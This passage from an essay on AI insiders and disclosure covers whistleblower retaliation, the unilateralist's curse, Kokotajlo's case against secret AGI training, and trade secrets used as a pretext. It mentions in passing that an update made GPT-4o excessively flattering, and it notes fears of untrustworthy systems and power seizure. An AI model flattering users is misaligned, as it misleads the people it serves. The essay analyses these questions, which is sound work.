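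The rule leaves out what happens to the insider. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, and four received death threats. The engineer may reasonably weigh these risks, which also affect the public, because someone who loses their job over a weak warning will not be there to give a stronger one later.

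### The unilateralist's curse

The engineer may not be the only person who knows about the water plant test. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show that well-meaning people will disclose too much if each of them can act alone. They compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

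In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the disclosure plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero discloses. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person discloses wrongly when their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If ten people make independent errors, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.841¹⁰, or 18%, so at least one discloses 82% of the time.

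None of these people is selfish or unusually careless. The average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the highest estimate decides the outcome.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If the disclosure is worth +1 and all ten must consent, it happens only 18% of the time, because one person who underestimates its value can block it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

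| Who decides | How often a disclosure worth −1 happens | How often a disclosure worth +1 happens |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of ten | 82% | Almost always |
| All ten must agree | Almost never | 18% |
| At least six of ten | 0.2% | 99% |

Vetoes can also remove much of the useful information from a report on a dangerous model. If a company, an evaluator and a government agency can each cut any passage, and each independently cuts 16% of the useful ones by mistake, the public loses about 40% of the useful passages.

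This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Colleagues at a lab see the same tests and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful disclosure would be 16% again, and voting would not lower it because all ten would vote the same way.

Recent experience suggests that the simple model exaggerates the risk that insiders will publish dangerous methods. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills about unreleased models. If 24 people could each have published a dangerous method and had judged it as the model assumes, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one would do so, yet the Axios report contained no such method. Many of the sources may not have known one, and Mills may have left details out. But they may also have seen that publishing a method would be much worse than −1,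 in which case an honest error would rarely be large enough to make publishing seem worthwhile.

The curse is more worrying when a disclosure's true value is close to zero. Many disclosures of a capability's extent are like this, including the engineer's figure of 14 plants out of 20.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, but at first he told nobody. He changed his mind when war began because he feared that Germany was working on one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg give this as a possible case of the curse and credit him with triggering the British bomb project. They may overstate his part, since George Thomson and others were also warning the British government. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, so in terms of the rule he had set B too high.

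### How to correct for it

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The most obvious way to weigh a disclosure is for everyone who knows the secret to share their evidence and reasons. This would help, for example, an engineer who doesn't know that the company has already briefed the government. But an insider may not know who else knows, and consulting people can itself spread the information. People who have seen the same evidence can also still disagree.

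An insider who can't consult anyone can set a higher bar for disclosure by imagining that their own estimate of its value is the highest in the group and asking whether they would still want to disclose. Their decision changes the outcome only in that situation. Sensible bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason.

The paper calculates how much higher the bar should be, assuming that the true values of possible disclosures vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and that people's errors in estimating them have the same standard deviation. The best bar is then 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. When four people each use a bar of zero, a disclosure worth −1 happens about half the time. A bar of 1 reduces that to 9%, while a disclosure worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. On similar assumptions, if the engineer's estimate of +10 could easily be off by 15 in either direction,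 it would fall below the bar for a group of four.

People can also agree to let somebody else decide, whatever they privately believe. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, but nobody would accept it. More realistically, they could follow an existing law or institution, hold a majority vote, or disclose only if a majority would probably vote for it.

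*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines what fully rational people would do without talking to each other. Suppose 15 people could each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they all act on their impressions and the paper is harmful, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will publish it.

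A more careful person notices that their choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which suggests that the others think the paper is harmful. So the careful person stays silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, silence is no longer evidence of what anyone thinks, and there is once more a reason to publish. The stable solution is for each person who favours publication to publish with a probability of about 15%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 43% for a harmful paper and 82% for a good one.

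Few people would settle such a question with a random number, and a majority vote would do far better, approving the harmful paper only 2% of the time. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much people lose by not consulting each other.

### Who gets a vote

Letting colleagues decide has a drawback in a company that may be doing something wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them, so the principle of conformity seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. They reply that the vote could include people outside the group, and many members of the public might have voted for the leak.

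This reply helps the engineer. A vote among people who saw the water plant test would include managers whose bonuses depend on the model's release, so it would not be a fair measure of the common good. The engineer could instead imagine a panel that also includes the security chiefs of several utilities and a few independent experts. That panel would probably want the utilities to know the capability exists, but would have no reason to want the attack program in a newspaper.

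*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle more generally. It argues that loyalty, the wish to fit in and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, and that another reason for caution would do more harm than good. It names Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among those who did good by defying the people around them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg accept that the curse may have been beneficial on balance, if other pressures made people too timid. They also suspect that we remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones.

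Beri and Baker's figures suggest that these pressures are strong. Fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40% of the whistleblowers in their sample, though they all spoke up anyway. The sample came from lists of well-known cases and included only warnings that eventually succeeded, so it cannot show how many people stayed silent.

As a rough calculation, suppose that nine in ten insiders who think disclosure is right are too frightened to do it. In a group of ten, a disclosure worth −1 would then happen 15% of the time instead of 82%, but one worth +1 would happen only 58% of the time instead of almost always. Fear would cancel most of the unilateralist's curse, but it would also suppress many good warnings. It is also a poor filter because it depends on the employer's power, not on the danger of the information. A manager has as much reason to punish a harmless but embarrassing disclosure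 as a dangerous one.

A colleague's silence is weak evidence about what they think. They may be silent because they believe disclosure would be harmful, but also because they have a mortgage or shares in the company, or have already told a regulator.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that society often has later checks that catch individual mistakes. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials test for them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three groups.

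An insider who reports confidentially needs to worry less about the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group acts for everyone. The regulator can investigate, consult others and decide to do nothing, so one optimistic employee does not decide the outcome alone. Once an engineer has published a method, it is too late for that check. Insiders should therefore set a higher bar mainly for public disclosures, and most of all for those that include methods or artefacts.

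### The argument over secrecy

Insiders also disagree about whether secrecy makes AI development safer. Some argue that public alarm feeds a race. They say that investors and governments see from headlines about a powerful model what they could have, and competitors then get more money and spend less time on safety. Hiroshima had a similar effect on Stalin, and publicity about GPT-3 persuaded other labs to build larger models. People who hold this view prefer to warn governments privately. Semafor argues that the real use of AI safety guidelines is to give the American government a head start on coming capabilities, including cyber ones that it would want to keep private anyway.

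Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Right to Warn letter, used to share the worry about a race. In April 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explained why he had changed his mind. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.

He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after reaching it. He expected this delay to grow as companies used their best systems to automate their own research, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and faster competition. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was safe. An even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously.

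Kokotajlo thinks this would probably end with a dangerous system that its makers wrongly trusted. If the system turned out to be safe, the people controlling it would have enormous power, and even well-meaning ones might be tempted to keep it. He also expects the company to bring in the president early. A president who had already approved the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than as a source of useful information.

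He argues that openness would do little harm because rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and China would learn the secrets through spying anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo does not want companies to publish everything. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and the companies to explain why they think those systems are safe, but he doesn't want terrorists to get the weights. He suggests that companies should:

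- publish their best internal test scores once their models reach an agreed level
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to internal models
- let employees criticise the company's safety case in public without asking permission.

### How well the arguments hold up

Kokotajlo is probably right that just knowing a capability exists now helps well-equipped rivals less than it once did. But the claim that they can't race any harder is too strong. A company whose computers are all busy can still move some of them from a weaker project to a more promising one, and it may learn which one to choose from a convincing report about a competitor. His comparison with the Manhattan Project has a similar problem. Soviet spies probably saved their country time, so keeping the details from them would have been worthwhile. A start-up that publishes open-weight models has no comparable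 spy service, so it may learn a secret only when somebody publishes it.

Giving access to 10,000 researchers also carries some risk. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of using a model to cause serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10%. Monitoring could greatly reduce that chance, as could withholding biological capabilities from researchers who don't study them.

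However, the argument about a race covers only one audience for a public warning. Jacob Coxon's resignation reportedly moved senators to act without giving competitors anything to copy. Secrecy has also failed to prevent a race, since the leading companies were competing intensely long before the recent warnings. And a government warned privately about a capability may build it, as the American government did after Einstein's letter.

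Companies' mistakes strengthen the case for outside checks. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* points out that OpenAI's tests missed the excessive flattery an update caused in GPT-4o, which outside experts might have caught. But such checks need not involve the whole public, as METR's redacted assessment showed.

Events since Kokotajlo wrote support him only in part. Companies do run powerful models for months without releasing them, and outsiders cannot examine them. But the existence of these models has not stayed secret, because many employees have talked to journalists.

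Some companies have also become more open. Liu (2026) reports in *模型太强而不敢发布* that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of its internal training figures for the first time. They show that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that models below 0.8 begin to show breakthrough abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and mathematics, and he proposed the measure as a possible basis for shared safety standards. Competitors can now compare their own models against these figures, so the disclosure may intensify the race, but it may also help companies agree to slow it.

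Much of the disagreement is about s, the time that rivals gain. In the invented example, telling the public that a capability exists stops being worthwhile if it saves rivals more than 3.5 months. The saving today is probably smaller in most cases, judging by how quickly labs have matched each other's announced models, but 3.5 months is within the range of possible values. Kokotajlo would also set B higher, because he thinks a warning could prevent a small group from seizing power as well as prevent accidents and attacks.

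The two sides disagree less about publishing methods and model weights. Someone who thinks secrecy is dangerous can still refuse to publish a method, and Kokotajlo's own proposals mostly concern what models can do and whether they are safe.

### When a hazard is a pretext

A company that wants to protect its profits can say that it is protecting the public. OpenAI was fairly frank about its competitive motive when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing the model's size or training data. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", though he expected safety to become an important reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). In STVP's *Open source vs closed source AI* (2024), he again said that the industry was in a "competitive phase" and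 that safety would one day be the obvious reason for not releasing models openly.

Models have become much more capable since 2023, so the safety reason is more plausible than it was then. But the commercial reason remains, so a company now has two motives for hiding the same facts and may not know which matters more.

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy is commercially valuable. Even the fact that a company has reached a capability can qualify. Hattingh examined draft laws in four American states that would make companies publish their safety plans but let them remove trade secrets. A company could remove information essential for judging a model's safety and still obey the law. It could also remove information that was merely embarrassing, because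 the drafts gave officials no clear procedure for challenging a trade secret claim.

Hattingh proposes requiring companies to publish a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, unless publication would endanger public safety or national security. The state's attorney general could challenge a company's redactions, and the company could suggest another way to give the public the same information. This would separate commercial reasons for secrecy from safety reasons, which a company can otherwise present together.

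Other industries have made similar claims. Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on* notes that food companies resisted nutrition labels for decades and that industries have often called disclosure rules an attack on trade secrets. AI companies also withhold much information with no obvious use as a weapon. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, ten of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclose none of the key information about their environmental impact, such as water use. Energy figures might help a rival estimate how much computing power a company uses, but it is hard to see how water figures would help an attacker.

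Secrecy can have innocent reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that labs may keep safety research to themselves to gain an advantage, but also because publishing takes time or the results could be misused. A company can also exaggerate a danger rather than hide it. Liu reports that some people regard warnings about models too powerful to release as boastful marketing.

An insider who hears that something is too dangerous to disclose could ask:

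1. Who could do harm with this detail, and what would they do next? "Attackers could break into these controllers" is a specific answer, while "it could be misused" is not.
2. Would the company still want to hide it if it had no competitors?
3. Does the company tell investors or customers the same thing when it helps sales?
4. Will it show the material to a qualified outsider who has promised secrecy and has no stake in the company?
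5. Did it call the information dangerous before the information became embarrassing?
6. What would have to happen for the information to become safe to publish?

The fourth question is probably the most useful, because a real hazard justifies limiting who sees the evidence but seldom justifies withholding it from every independent reader. A company may refuse in good faith, since each additional reader could leak the material. But a company that refuses every independent reader is asking people to trust its judgement on a matter where it has a lot of money at stake.

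These questions lead to different answers in well-known cases. The unfixed software flaws that Anthropic kept from the public look like a genuine hazard, because the company gave the details to the people who could fix them. The American army's reason for classifying Szilard's petition after Hiroshima looks like a pretext, because the petition contained no technical secrets. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report is harder to judge. Helping competitors by publishing it would have been both a commercial loss and a possible danger, but Anthropic did let METR read the evidence.

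Insiders can ask themselves some of the same questions. An employee whose shares would lose value after a scandal may find it easy to believe that silence is the responsible choice, and one who is angry with a manager may find it just as easy to believe that the public needs to know everything. In either case, it helps to write down the estimates of a, s and m before deciding, and to ask a lawyer or another adviser bound by confidentiality which estimate looks least convincing.
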